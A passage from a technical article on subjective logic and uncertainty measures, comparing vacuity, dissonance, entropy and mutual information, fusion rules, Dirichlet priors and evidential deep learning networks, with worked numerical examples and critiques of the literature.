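| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.58 bits |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.18 bits |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.11 bits |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.42 bits |

The first two opinions have the same entropy but differ in vacuity and dissonance. In the last row, the bracketed fraction is 0/0. Jøsang and colleagues say that such fractions should equal 1, but this would give the opinion a dissonance of 0.9 even though it contains no conflicting beliefs. The value should be 0, which is also the formula's limit as the rivals' masses approach zero.

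Dissonance resembles aleatoric uncertainty, because a random process produces evidence for several outcomes. The veteran's opinion about the fair coin has a dissonance of 0.9998. But the two quantities differ, since the newcomer's dissonance is 0 although the coin may well be fair. Dissonance also doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, so three equally supported outcomes give no higher dissonance than two do. Jøsang and colleagues also list causes of dissonance unrelated to chance, such as a faulty sensor or a source that lies.

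### The Ellsberg paradox

The urn with 30 red balls comes from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. People first choose whether to win $100 if the ball is red or if it is black. They then choose between winning on red or yellow and winning on black or yellow. Most people choose red in the first case, and black or yellow in the second. If they want the best chance of winning, the first choice implies that they think red is more probable than black. The second implies the opposite, because yellow wins under both options.

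Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, describes the four bets as opinions.

| The bet wins on | b | d | u | a | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Within each pair, the projected probabilities are equal but u differs. Jøsang proposes that people choose the option with the higher projected probability and, in a tie, the one with the lower u. This rule predicts both popular choices.

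The opinions describe the difference between the bets well, but the rule does little to explain the preference. Jøsang supports the rule by citing Ellsberg's findings, the same findings it has to explain. The rule also applies only when the projected probabilities are exactly equal. If we remove one red ball, they become 29/89 for red and 30/89 for black, so under the rule, black is now the better bet. Many people who dislike unknown odds would presumably still choose red. To predict that choice, the rule would need to penalise u even when there is no tie.

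The u in this table also differs from vacuity in the later, narrower sense. The mass of 2/3 is on {black, yellow}, so an opinion about all three colours would have a vagueness of 2/3 and no vacuity. Reducing the question to "black or not black" merges vagueness and vacuity into u.

### Aleatory and epistemic opinions

Jøsang also uses the words "aleatory" and "epistemic", but for a different distinction from the one in machine learning. An aleatory opinion is about a repeatable process, and its evidence comes from counting outcomes. An epistemic opinion is about a one-time event, and its evidence comes from knowledge of that event. For example, Jøsang and colleagues call the uncertainty about a possibly loaded die aleatory and say that enough throws will reduce it. In machine learning, uncertainty that shrinks with more data is the standard example of epistemic uncertainty.

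| Question | Jøsang's usage | Machine-learning usage |
|---|---|---|
| How will a coin known to be fair land? | Aleatory, with almost no vacuity | Aleatoric |
| Is this die loaded? | Aleatory, with high vacuity | Epistemic |
| Did Lee Harvey Oswald kill President Kennedy? | Epistemic | Epistemic |

Jøsang uses "aleatory" and "epistemic" to classify questions, whereas machine-learning researchers use the corresponding terms to classify uncertainty. Vacuity is therefore the closest match to epistemic uncertainty in machine learning, in both aleatory and epistemic opinions.

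For one-off events, Jøsang considers it meaningless to hold belief and disbelief at the same time. Someone who puts 0.5 on "Oswald killed Kennedy" and 0.5 on its negation is really ignorant, on this view, and should hold a vacuous opinion. The remedy is to turn as much belief as possible into vacuity without changing the projected probabilities. The result is an uncertainty-maximised opinion, with

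u_max = min_k (P_k / a_k)

and new belief masses of P_k − a_k u_max. At least one of these is always zero. For example, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, ½) has a projected probability of 0.8 and becomes (0.6, 0, 0.4, ½).

Uncertainty maximisation discards information about the evidence behind an opinion. One historian may have read a hundred documents that point to Oswald and a hundred that point away from him, while another has read nothing. After maximisation with a base rate of one half, both have a vacuous opinion. Yet one new document should hardly change the first historian's view, while it might change the second's a lot.

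The vacuous opinion also corresponds to the newcomer's flat curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1. For a question whose answer is either yes or no, putting half the plausibility on 0 and half on 1 would be more accurate, as for the coin with either two heads or two tails.

### Combining two sources

Subjective logic has rules for calculating with opinions. Cumulative fusion combines sources that have independent evidence about the same question. If the sources have opinions (b₁, d₁, u₁) and (b₂, d₂, u₂) and share a base rate, the fused opinion is

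b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / κ

d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / κ

u = u₁u₂ / κ

where κ = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂.

Suppose two inspectors test the same machine in different weeks. The first sees 7 good items and 1 faulty one, which gives the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The second sees 2 good and 6 faulty, which gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Then κ is 0.36 and the fused opinion is (0.5, 0.389, 0.111). A single inspector who had seen all 9 good and 7 faulty items would have the same opinion, since 9/18 = 0.5, 7/18 = 0.389 and 2/18 = 0.111.

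Vacuity falls from 0.2 to 0.111 because there is twice as much evidence. Dissonance is 0.2 for the first inspector and 0.4 for the second, but 0.778 for the fused opinion. The rule assumes that the machine worked the same way in both weeks, which these results make doubtful. If the machine broke down between the two weeks, the fused opinion has low vacuity even though half of its evidence is out of date.

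Cumulative fusion also requires the evidence to be independent. If both inspectors had watched the same eight items and each held the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), it would count every item twice and return (0.778, 0.111, 0.111). For such cases, Jøsang recommends averaging the evidence, which here leaves the opinion unchanged. His example is a jury, whose members all hear the same testimony, so adding jurors does not add evidence.

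Dempster–Shafer theory combines sources with Dempster's rule, which multiplies their masses, gives each product to the overlap of the two sets, discards products whose sets don't overlap, and rescales the rest. If two witnesses each hold the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1), Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.99, while cumulative fusion gives 0.947. Each witness's opinion is equivalent to 18 favourable observations, so together they have 36, which gives a belief of 36/38, or 0.947. A belief of 0.99 would require 198 favourable observations.

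Dempster's rule gives a badly wrong result in a famous counterexample by Lotfi Zadeh, which Jøsang retells as a murder case. One witness assigns a belief mass of 0.99 to Peter and 0.01 to Paul, and the other assigns 0.99 to Mary and 0.01 to Paul. Paul is the only suspect to whom both assign any mass, so the rule makes his guilt certain. Jøsang later argued that the rule is sound but suits a different task. If the same numbers are two friends' preferences among three films, it makes sense to choose the only film both will accept.

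Sources may also be unreliable. To allow for this, one multiplies a source's belief and disbelief by one's trust in the source and adds the mass removed to the vacuity. If a judge's trust in a witness is 0.9 and the witness's opinion is (0.9, 0, 0.1), the judge's opinion becomes (0.81, 0, 0.19). Belief falls by only a tenth, but the equivalent number of observations falls by more than half, from 18 to about 8.5. At this level of trust, even a witness with unlimited evidence counts for at most 18 observations.

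### Objections to the fusion rule

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues examined these foundations in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* (2014) and concluded that they could not recommend subjective logic for combining information. Their main complaint is that its formula for fused belief contains b₁u₂ and b₂u₁ but not b₁b₂. In Dempster's rule, the product b₁b₂ represents agreement between the sources, and they consider it illogical to leave it out.

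The products in Jøsang's formula have a different origin. A belief mass b with vacuity u stands for 2b/u observations, so adding two sources' evidence gives

2b₁/u₁ + 2b₂/u₂ = 2(b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁u₂)

The terms b₁u₂ and b₂u₁ appear because the two fractions need a common denominator. The sum already includes the agreement, which is why two witnesses at 0.9 reach 0.947. For independent observations of a process with a fixed rate, Bayes' rule requires adding the evidence, as the coin tosses showed. Dezert and colleagues suspect that adding it is a mistake. Their objection is stronger when the opinions don't come from counts, because nothing about a witness's 0.9 belief that Peter is the murderer makes it equivalent to 18 observations.

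They also note that the formula becomes 0/0 when both sources have zero vacuity, though they don't consider this very serious. If both vacuities shrink towards zero at the same rate, the result is a simple average, so probabilities of 90% and 50% combine to give 70%. But this assumes that the sources have equal amounts of evidence. If the first had ten times as much as the second, the result would be 86%. Zero vacuity implies infinite evidence, which no real source has, so such opinions are best avoided.

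The objection to merging different base rates is sound. Cumulative fusion averages the sources' base rates and gives more weight to the source with more evidence. Jøsang admits that this averaging is a technical convenience and doesn't follow from statistics. Two people who start from different priors can pool their observations, but the observations don't determine whose prior to use.

### Objections to the link with Beta distributions

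Dezert and colleagues also criticise the conversion of opinions into Beta distributions, first because Jøsang has published conflicting formulas for it. An early version set the first parameter to 1 + b/u, and a later one set it to 2a + 2b/u, with corresponding formulas for the second parameter. For the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, ½), the early version gives Beta(4.5, 1.5), with a mean of 0.75, and the later one gives Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.8. The later formula is consistent with the projected probability, which is also 0.8, so the conflict doesn't undermine the current version.

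The second criticism is that the conversion is not one-to-one, which is true if the base rate can vary. The opinions (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.62, 0.18, 0.2, 0.9) both give Beta(8, 2). We can't tell from the curve alone how much of the support for x came from evidence and how much from the base rate. Both opinions have the same vacuity. Once the base rate is fixed, each Beta distribution corresponds to at most one opinion.

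Their third point is the most serious. Belief and plausibility give only the limits of an interval, which don't determine the shape of a probability density. In the urn example, the opinion about black, (0, 1/3, 2/3, ½), converts to Beta(1, 2). This gives an 11% chance that more than two thirds of the balls are black, even though we know that at most 60 of the 90 are.

Jøsang avoids a contradiction by denying that belief and plausibility are bounds on the probability. He argues that nobody can know the probability of a real event, or limits on it, with certainty. That is reasonable for the inspectors, whose eight items don't rule out any failure rate between 0 and 1, but wrong for the urn, where we do know the limits. The Beta conversion therefore suits opinions that summarise counts, but can misrepresent other kinds of partial knowledge.

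Other operations are only approximate even for counts. Suppose x and y are independent propositions, and our opinion about each is vacuous with a base rate of one half. The opinion that both are true is then vacuous with a base rate of one quarter, which corresponds to Beta(0.5, 1.5). The exact distribution of the product of two uniformly distributed probabilities has the same mean, 0.25, but its variance is 0.049 instead of 0.063. In the foreword to Jøsang's 2016 book, Lance Kaplan writes that he knows of no statistical verification of belief theories, whose supporters usually rely on anecdotal examples. Subjective logic interests him because it connects beliefs to Dirichlet distributions, and he believes that it can be justified statistically, perhaps with changes to some operations. He writes that it is an open problem when its approximations are good enough.

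## Vacuity as the concentration of a Dirichlet distribution

When an opinion summarises counts, it contains exactly the same information as its corresponding Dirichlet distribution. Its vacuity depends only on the Dirichlet strength S and on how many observations the base rates count as.

### From evidence to an opinion and back

Suppose we have seen class k e_k times, and we treat the base rates a_k as if they were worth W further observations. The Dirichlet parameters are then

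α_k = e_k + W a_k

The base rates add up to one, so S is W plus the total evidence. The opinion expresses each part as a share of S:

b_k = e_k / S

u = W / S

Vacuity is therefore the fraction of S that comes from the base rates. Substituting these masses into the projected probability gives

P_k = b_k + a_k u = (e_k + W a_k) / S = α_k / S

which is the mean of the Dirichlet distribution. To go from an opinion back to the evidence, we use e_k = W b_k / u.

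Jøsang (2007), in *Probabilistic Logic under Uncertainty*, derives the mapping by requiring the projected probability to equal the Dirichlet mean. He also requires belief to rise with the evidence for a class, and vacuity to fall as total evidence grows. These conditions do not uniquely determine the mapping, but the formulas above follow if we also assume that the masses depend only on the evidence, so that the equality must hold for every choice of base rates.

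In Jøsang's example, someone draws 6 red balls, 1 black and 1 yellow from an urn, replacing each ball. With W = 2 and equal base rates, S is 10, the belief masses are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and the vacuity is 0.2. The projected probability of red is 0.6 + 0.2/3 = 0.667. The Dirichlet parameter for red is 6.667, and dividing it by S gives the same probability.

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, state that the mapping is one-to-one for fixed base rates and W, but it covers only distributions in which every α_k is at least W a_k. For example, with W = 2 and equal base rates, Beta(0.5, 0.5) would need −0.5 observations of each outcome.

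### What the prior weight means

After N observations, vacuity is W/(W + N), so it falls from 1 to 1/2 after W observations. *Subjective Networks*, by Ivanovska, Jøsang and colleagues, accordingly describes W as the amount of evidence needed to overcome the prior.

Two values of W are common. Jøsang sets W to 2 for any number of classes, while the original evidential networks use the number of classes, K. Setting W to K gives every class a starting parameter of 1, so the distribution is uniform before any evidence is added. The two choices are identical for two classes but give very different results for 1,000.

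| With 1,000 classes | W = 1,000 | W = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameter for each class | 1 | 0.002 |
| Observations needed to halve vacuity | 1,000 | 2 |
| Probability of a class after one observation, of that class | 0.2% | 33% |
| Vacuity after 100 observations, all of one class | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Probability of that class after those 100 observations | 9% | 98% |

If a hundred experts all label a photograph "zebra", the 9% probability that W = 1,000 gives for zebra among 1,000 classes is far too low. But W = 2 can give too much weight to a single observation. If the 1,000 classes are the tickets in a repeated lottery, one win shouldn't raise a ticket's chance of winning the next draw to 33%.

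Chen and colleagues point out that subjective logic doesn't require W = K. They describe W as balancing the proportions of the evidence against its amount. If W is tiny, the prediction depends almost entirely on the proportions, so one zebra label counts for nearly as much as a hundred. The amount matters more when W is large. They therefore treat W as a setting to tune in training. In *Inference with Multinomial Data*, de Campos and Benavoli argue for weakening the prior as the number of categories grows. By mean squared error, the observed frequencies then become better estimates than the usual Bayesian ones.

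Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to combine the two choices in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. Their W starts at K and falls towards a constant as evidence accumulates. With 1,000 classes and a constant of 2, a single observation reduces W from 1,000 to about 3. The parameter of every unobserved class then falls from 1 to 0.003, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating would leave it unchanged.

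Jøsang notes that W cancels out of the formula for combining sources by cumulative fusion, so if two people share the same W and base rates, their masses give the same fused opinion whatever W is.

### Three opinions compared

With W = 3 and equal base rates, an opinion about three classes with no evidence has Dirichlet parameters (1, 1, 1). An opinion with 30 observations of each class has parameters (31, 31, 31), and one with 90 observations of a single class has parameters (91, 1, 1).

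The average entropy of a Dirichlet distribution has an exact formula. When the parameters are whole numbers, it is

E[H] = Σ_k (α_k / S) · [1/(α_k + 1) + 1/(α_k + 2) + … + 1/S]

With no evidence, the bracket is 1/2 + 1/3 for every class, so the average entropy is 0.833 nats. The entropy of the mean prediction is log 3, or 1.099 nats, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.265.

| Evidence | Vacuity | Dissonance | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
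|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.032 | 0.968 | 1.099 | 1.088 | 0.011 |
| 90, 0, 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.110 | 0.009 |

As before, vacuity and dissonance distinguish no evidence from evenly split evidence, while total entropy doesn't. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*. They also conclude that mutual information can't distinguish the two cases, because it is lower than expected entropy in both. That doesn't follow, since mutual information in the table is 25 times higher with no evidence than with evenly split evidence.

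### Why the entropy split finds noise where there is no evidence

With no evidence, vacuity is at its maximum, yet the entropy split attributes 0.833 of the 1.099 nats, or 76%, to aleatoric uncertainty. This looks like a contradiction, because no one can learn that a process is noisy without evidence.

The estimate of the noise is only an average over the prior, as it was for the newcomer's untossed coin. A uniform Dirichlet distribution weights every possible set of class probabilities equally, and most of those sets spread the probability fairly widely across the classes, so the average entropy is high.

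The effect is stronger with more classes. With 1,000 classes and W = 1,000, the expected entropy before any data is 6.49 of a possible 6.91 nats, so the split counts 94% of the uncertainty as aleatoric. With W = 2, the expected entropy is only 1.50 nats, and the aleatoric share falls to 22%. Vacuity is 1 in both cases because the predictor has seen no data. The blog post *Dirichlet Distributions and Entropy* (2009) describes the underlying problem, which is that the parameter of a symmetric Dirichlet prior largely determines which shapes the unknown distribution may have, even when we have no reason to expect those shapes.

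Vacuity also differs from mutual information, which measures how much learning the true class probabilities would reduce uncertainty about the class, on average. This reduction is modest under a uniform prior. Vacuity is the share of the prediction that rests on the base rates. It includes no estimate of the noise, so 1 − u does not measure aleatoric uncertainty. For example, 1 − u is 0.968 for both the evenly split and the one-sided evidence, although the first suggests a very noisy process and the second a nearly certain one.

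### When vacuity and mutual information agree

The two measures become nearly proportional when there is plenty of evidence for every class. Liu, Gao and colleagues prove that

mutual information ≈ (K − 1) / (2S)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/S². We can see where this comes from by adding up the classes. For a narrow distribution, class k contributes about half its variance divided by its mean m_k. A Dirichlet's variance is m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1), so the contribution is (1 − m_k)/(2(S + 1)). The means add up to one, so the contributions add up to (K − 1)/(2(S + 1)), which is almost the same as (K − 1)/(2S) when S is large.

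Since u = W/S, mutual information is about u(K − 1)/(2W). If the number of classes K and W are fixed, vacuity and mutual information rank cases in the same order, so a threshold on one works as well as a threshold on the other.

But the proof requires every α_k to be large, not just their sum, and a confident classifier has little evidence for most classes. In the table above, the formula gives 0.0108 nats for both opinions with 90 observations, which is less than 1% too high for the evenly split evidence but 18% too high for the one-sided evidence. Because of such errors, vacuity and mutual information can rank close cases differently. Evidence of (34, 34, 34) has lower vacuity than (90, 0, 0) (0.029 against 0.032) but slightly higher mutual information (0.0095 nats against 0.0091).

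The formula fails badly when the starting parameters are tiny. With 1,000 classes, W = 2 and 98 observations of one class, it gives 5.0 nats, while the true mutual information is 0.11 nats.

### Unfamiliar inputs and mistakes

If vacuity measures missing evidence, it should be high for unfamiliar inputs, while dissonance should be high where classes overlap and mistakes are common. Zhao and colleagues tested both ideas in 2020 with small graph neural networks, which classify the items in a network from their features and links. Their datasets included Cora, which contains scientific papers linked by citations, and Amazon Photo, which links products that people often buy together. They used only 20 labelled training items per category and left some categories out of training to create unfamiliar items.

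Each score below is the probability, in per cent, that a randomly chosen mistake receives a higher value than a randomly chosen correct answer, or that a randomly chosen unfamiliar item receives a higher value than a randomly chosen familiar one.

| Signal | Mistakes, Cora | Unfamiliar items, Cora | Unfamiliar items, Amazon Photo | Amazon Photo, without the distance prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | 70.6 | 87.6 | 93.4 | 64.0 |
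| Dissonance | 82.4 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Total entropy | 77.7 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 79.8 |
| Mutual information | 68.8 | 70.8 | 32.2 | 52.6 |

As expected, dissonance was best at finding mistakes and vacuity at finding unfamiliar items. The same pattern held on the other datasets. But dissonance was only modestly better at finding mistakes. On Cora, the entropy of an ordinary softmax network scored 79.6, only 2.8 points below dissonance.

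The last column shows that vacuity's success on Amazon Photo came from an addition to the training. Before training, Zhao and colleagues estimated the evidence for each item from its distance to the labelled items. A labelled item contributed 0.24 observations for its class at a distance of one link, 0.05 at two links and 0.004 at three. Training then pulled the network's Dirichlet parameters towards these estimates. Without this step, vacuity did much worse than entropy. So on this dataset, the network detected unfamiliar items largely because the estimates used in training already reflected how far each item was from the labelled ones. On four of the six datasets, a simpler evidential network without the distance estimates also did better with vacuity than with entropy, though on three of them by little more than a point.

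Zhao and colleagues suggest that mutual information may have scored poorly because the networks had processed the features of the unlabelled items during training. They calculated mutual information from disagreement between dropout passes, and this training may have made the passes agree. Their other suggestion is less convincing. They prove that mutual information is always smaller than vacuity when W = K, and suggest that it may therefore capture less about unfamiliar items, but the scores depend only on how a signal ranks the items, not on its size. The experiment doesn't test the near-proportional relationship described above, because it didn't calculate mutual information from the spread of a single Dirichlet distribution.

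### Does a uniform Dirichlet express ignorance?

A vacuous opinion with W = K and equal base rates corresponds to the uniform Dirichlet distribution. This distribution assigns definite probabilities that depend on how we divide the possibilities into outcomes, even though it seems a natural way to represent complete ignorance.

Suppose we know nothing about the colours of the marbles in a bag. If the possible outcomes are "red" and "not red", a uniform distribution over their proportions gives a 50% chance that more than half of the marbles are red. If the outcomes are red, blue and green, this chance falls to 25%, even though we have learned nothing more about the bag. With 1,000 possible colours, the chance that more than 1% of the marbles are red is only about 1 in 23,000.

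Statisticians have proposed several other priors for ignorance, and Harold Jeffreys devised one of the best known. In *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Kass and Wasserman (1996) describe how he moved away from the idea that a prior could be the unique representation of ignorance and came to think that people should choose priors by convention.

A central objection in Walley (1996) is that inferences should not depend on which set of possible outcomes we use to describe the observations, since we may not know what is possible. In his main example, six draws from a bag include one red marble. The table shows the probability that the next marble is red for different numbers of possible colours, under the priors that *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) lists.

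| Prior | W | 2 colours | 4 colours | 100 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Perks | 1 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Jeffreys | K/2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Uniform | K | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Only Haldane's prior, with W = 0, gives a stable answer. But it is useless as a model of ignorance, because after a single red marble it predicts red with certainty and vacuity is zero.

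Subjective logic can avoid the problem by keeping W and the base rate of red fixed when the list changes. In the urn example, Jøsang merges black and yellow into one category but keeps W = 2 and a base rate of 1/3 for red, so the projected probability of red stays at 0.667. But we still have to justify the base rate of 1/3.

### Walley's interval

Walley's solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, avoids choosing base rates. It starts with every Dirichlet distribution whose parameters add up to a fixed number s, and updates all of them on the same data. If class k occurs n_k times in n observations, the predicted probabilities range from

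n_k / (n + s) to (n_k + s) / (n + s)

The lower limit is the prediction for a base rate approaching 0, and the upper limit is the prediction for a base rate approaching 1. The width of the interval is s/(n + s).

If s = W, the lower limit is the belief mass b_k, the upper limit is b_k + u, and the width is the vacuity u. For one red marble in six draws and s = 2, the interval runs from 0.125 to 0.375, so the corresponding opinion has a belief of 0.125 in red and a vacuity of 0.25. Before any draws, the interval runs from 0 to 1 and the vacuity is 1.

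On this reading, vacuity is how much the prediction could change if we changed the base rate, so we don't need a uniform prior to represent ignorance. It is the same for 2 colours or 100, provided that s doesn't depend on the number of colours. Setting W = K loses this advantage, because after the same six draws vacuity would be 0.25 for two colours and 0.94 for 100.

The limits apply to the prediction, not to the true proportion of red marbles. With a base rate of one half, the marbles give a Beta(2, 6) distribution, under which the true proportion has a 41% chance of lying outside the interval.

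The model also does not specify a value for s. According to Bernard, the model learns too quickly as s approaches zero and never learns anything as s grows without limit. The usual recommendation is a value between 1 and 2, which is close to Jøsang's W = 2 but far from W = K when there are many classes.

### Should conflicting evidence raise uncertainty?

Vacuity depends on the amount of evidence but not on whether the evidence agrees. Wang and Singh (2007), in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, consider this a mistake. In their example, Alice has dealt with Bob four times. They argue that she should be most certain about him if all four experiences were good or all were bad, and least certain if two were good and two bad. Jøsang's formula, in the version they use (W = 1), gives a certainty, 1 − u, of 0.80 in every case.

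They propose to measure certainty by how far the distribution over Bob's probability of behaving well, f(p), is from uniform:

certainty = ½ ∫ |f(p) − 1| dp

The integral runs from 0 to 1. The certainty is 0 for a uniform distribution and approaches 1 for a narrow spike. The table compares the uncertainty, 1 minus this certainty, with other measures. All the measures start from a uniform prior.

| Measure | 4 good, 0 bad | 3 good, 1 bad | 2 good, 2 bad |
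|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity, W = 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Wang and Singh's uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.076 |

Wang and Singh are right that the same number of observations can determine a probability more or less precisely. The standard deviation is about a third higher when the evidence is evenly split. 1 − u doesn't reflect this difference, so it shouldn't be read as "how precisely we know Bob's reliability". But mutual information hardly changes, so the value of learning Bob's true reliability is nearly the same in all three cases.

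A drawback of their measure is that it combines the amount of evidence and its agreement into one number. About 18 evenly split experiences give the same certainty, 0.54, as four good ones, but Alice would learn much more from one further experience after the four than after the 18. Vacuity distinguishes the two cases. With W = 2, it is 0.10 after the 18 experiences and 0.33 after the four. Dissonance, which Jøsang and colleagues defined later, measures the conflict separately.

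Wang and Singh's masses also give a projected probability that can differ from the Dirichlet mean. After four good experiences with Bob and no bad ones, the belief is 0.45, the disbelief 0.09 and the uncertainty 0.46. With a base rate of one half, the projected probability is 0.68, although the Dirichlet mean is 0.83. The disbelief is positive even though Bob has never behaved badly. Recovering the evidence from their masses takes a numerical search, whereas Jøsang's mapping gives it directly as e_k = W b_k / u.

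## Networks trained to output evidence

An evidential network estimates the evidence for each class from the picture, because a new picture comes with no counts. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the best-known design, which needs only one network and one pass per prediction.

### From scores to an opinion

Up to its last step, the network is an ordinary classifier that computes one score per class. Sensoy and colleagues replace softmax with ReLU, so that negative scores become zero. They treat the results as evidence e_k and add one to each:

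α_k = e_k + 1

This is the mapping from opinions to Dirichlet distributions with equal base rates and a prior weight of K. The class probabilities are α_k/S and the vacuity is K/S.

Suppose a network that distinguishes dogs, wolves and cats gives a photograph the scores 4, 1 and −2.

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Evidence e_k | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Dirichlet parameter α_k | 5 | 2 | 1 |
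| Class probability | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Belief mass | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

The parameters add up to 8, so the vacuity is 3/8, or 0.375. Softmax would turn the same scores into probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002.

The network learns to output whatever evidence values lower the training loss, so their meaning depends on that loss and not on a count of actual observations.

### What the loss rewards

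Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses. If c is the correct class, the first is log S − log α_c, the negative logarithm of the averaged probability. The second averages the logarithmic loss over all the class probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution considers plausible. It equals ψ(S) − ψ(α_c), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ. They found that both produced excessive belief masses and were less stable than the third, which averages the squared error:

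loss = Σ_k [ (y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1) ]

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p_k is α_k/S. The first part is the squared error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. If the photograph shows a dog, the error is 0.219 and the variance is 0.059, so the loss is 0.278.

This loss may leave some evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to treat a large loop as evidence for the digit 0. Some sixes have the same loop, but if there are few of them, weakening the evidence from loops may cost more on the zeros than it saves on the sixes. They therefore add a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. It resets the correct class's parameter to 1, which gives new parameters α̃_k with sum S̃, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform Dirichlet distribution:

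KL = log [ Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) Π_k Γ(α̃_k)) ] + Σ_k (α̃_k − 1) [ψ(α̃_k) − ψ(S̃)]

For the dog, the parameters (5, 2, 1) become (1, 2, 1), and the penalty is log 3 − 5/6, or 0.265. The penalty's weight in training epoch t is min(1, t/10), so it rises from 0.1 in the first epoch to 1 in the tenth. If the penalty had full weight from the start, it might drive the evidence to zero for examples that the network would later have learned to classify.

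The table compares several outputs at full weight.

| Evidence | Correct class | Error | Variance | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | Dog | 0.219 | 0.059 | 0.265 | 0.543 |
| 4, 1, 0 | Wolf | 0.969 | 0.059 | 1.241 | 2.269 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Any | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.833 |
| 40, 10, 0 | Dog | 0.095 | 0.007 | 2.447 | 2.549 |

If the photograph shows a wolf, the loss is much lower with no evidence than with evidence for a dog, so training discourages the network from outputting evidence for the wrong class. Most of the evidence in the last row supports the correct class, but the loss is still higher than with no evidence because the penalty on the evidence for "wolf" is so large.

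### The original experiments

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a small image classifier. On handwritten digits, the method was 99.3% accurate, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary softmax network. On photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes, it was 83% accurate, compared with 76% for softmax, 79% for a deep ensemble and 84% for Monte Carlo dropout.

The digit networks then classified pictures of letters, and the photograph networks classified pictures from the other five classes. The evidential network's predictions were closer to maximum entropy than those of any other method. When an image of the digit 1 was gradually rotated, the softmax network confidently classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. On images altered to cause mistakes, dropout was the most accurate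 method but remained confident when wrong, while the evidential network was much less confident in its errors.

These were strong results for a method that takes no more computation than an ordinary classifier. But the main comparisons used the entropy of the averaged prediction rather than vacuity, so that all methods were measured the same way. They show that the class probabilities became more even on unfamiliar images, but not whether vacuity can distinguish ignorance from noise.

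### Prior Networks

Training only on familiar images does not directly teach a network how to handle unfamiliar ones. Malinin and Gales (2018) address this in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* by including out-of-distribution examples in training.

They distinguish three sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty is aleatoric, model uncertainty concerns the network's weights, and distributional uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the training inputs and the test inputs. Each has its own factor in the prediction:

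P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ P(y | θ) p(θ | x, w) p(w | D) dθ dw

The first factor describes the noise in the outcome y when the class probabilities θ are known. The second is the Dirichlet distribution that a network with weights w outputs for the input x, and its spread represents distributional uncertainty. The third is the posterior over the weights. In practice, Malinin and Gales use a single setting of the weights, which removes the third factor.

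Distributional uncertainty is a kind of epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from not knowing the true probabilities for an unfamiliar input. Bayesian methods count it as part of model uncertainty. A follow-up paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), calls it "knowledge uncertainty" and uses that term as a synonym for epistemic uncertainty.

A Prior Network is trained to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a target Dirichlet distribution and the network's output. For three classes, one might choose a strength of 100 and give each wrong class a probability of 1%, so that the target for an in-distribution picture of a dog is Dirichlet(98, 1, 1). Every out-of-distribution example has the flat target Dirichlet(1, 1, 1). The user chooses the strength, so it doesn't reflect the amount of data. A class with ten training pictures has the same target strength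 as a class with ten thousand.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Malinin and Gales calculated the probability that a random unfamiliar image would have higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. When the unfamiliar images were pictures of house numbers, the probability was 98.5% for the Prior Network, 90.8% for an ordinary network and 90.6% for dropout. The Prior Network's error rate on familiar images was 8.5%, compared with 8.0%.

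A harder test added heavy noise to handwritten digits in both training and testing, and used characters from other alphabets as the unfamiliar images. An ordinary network's entropy scored only 58.4%. The Prior Network still scored 99.8% with differential entropy, which is the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution itself and is highest when that distribution is flat. But with the mutual information of the same distributions, it scored 22.3%, far worse than guessing.

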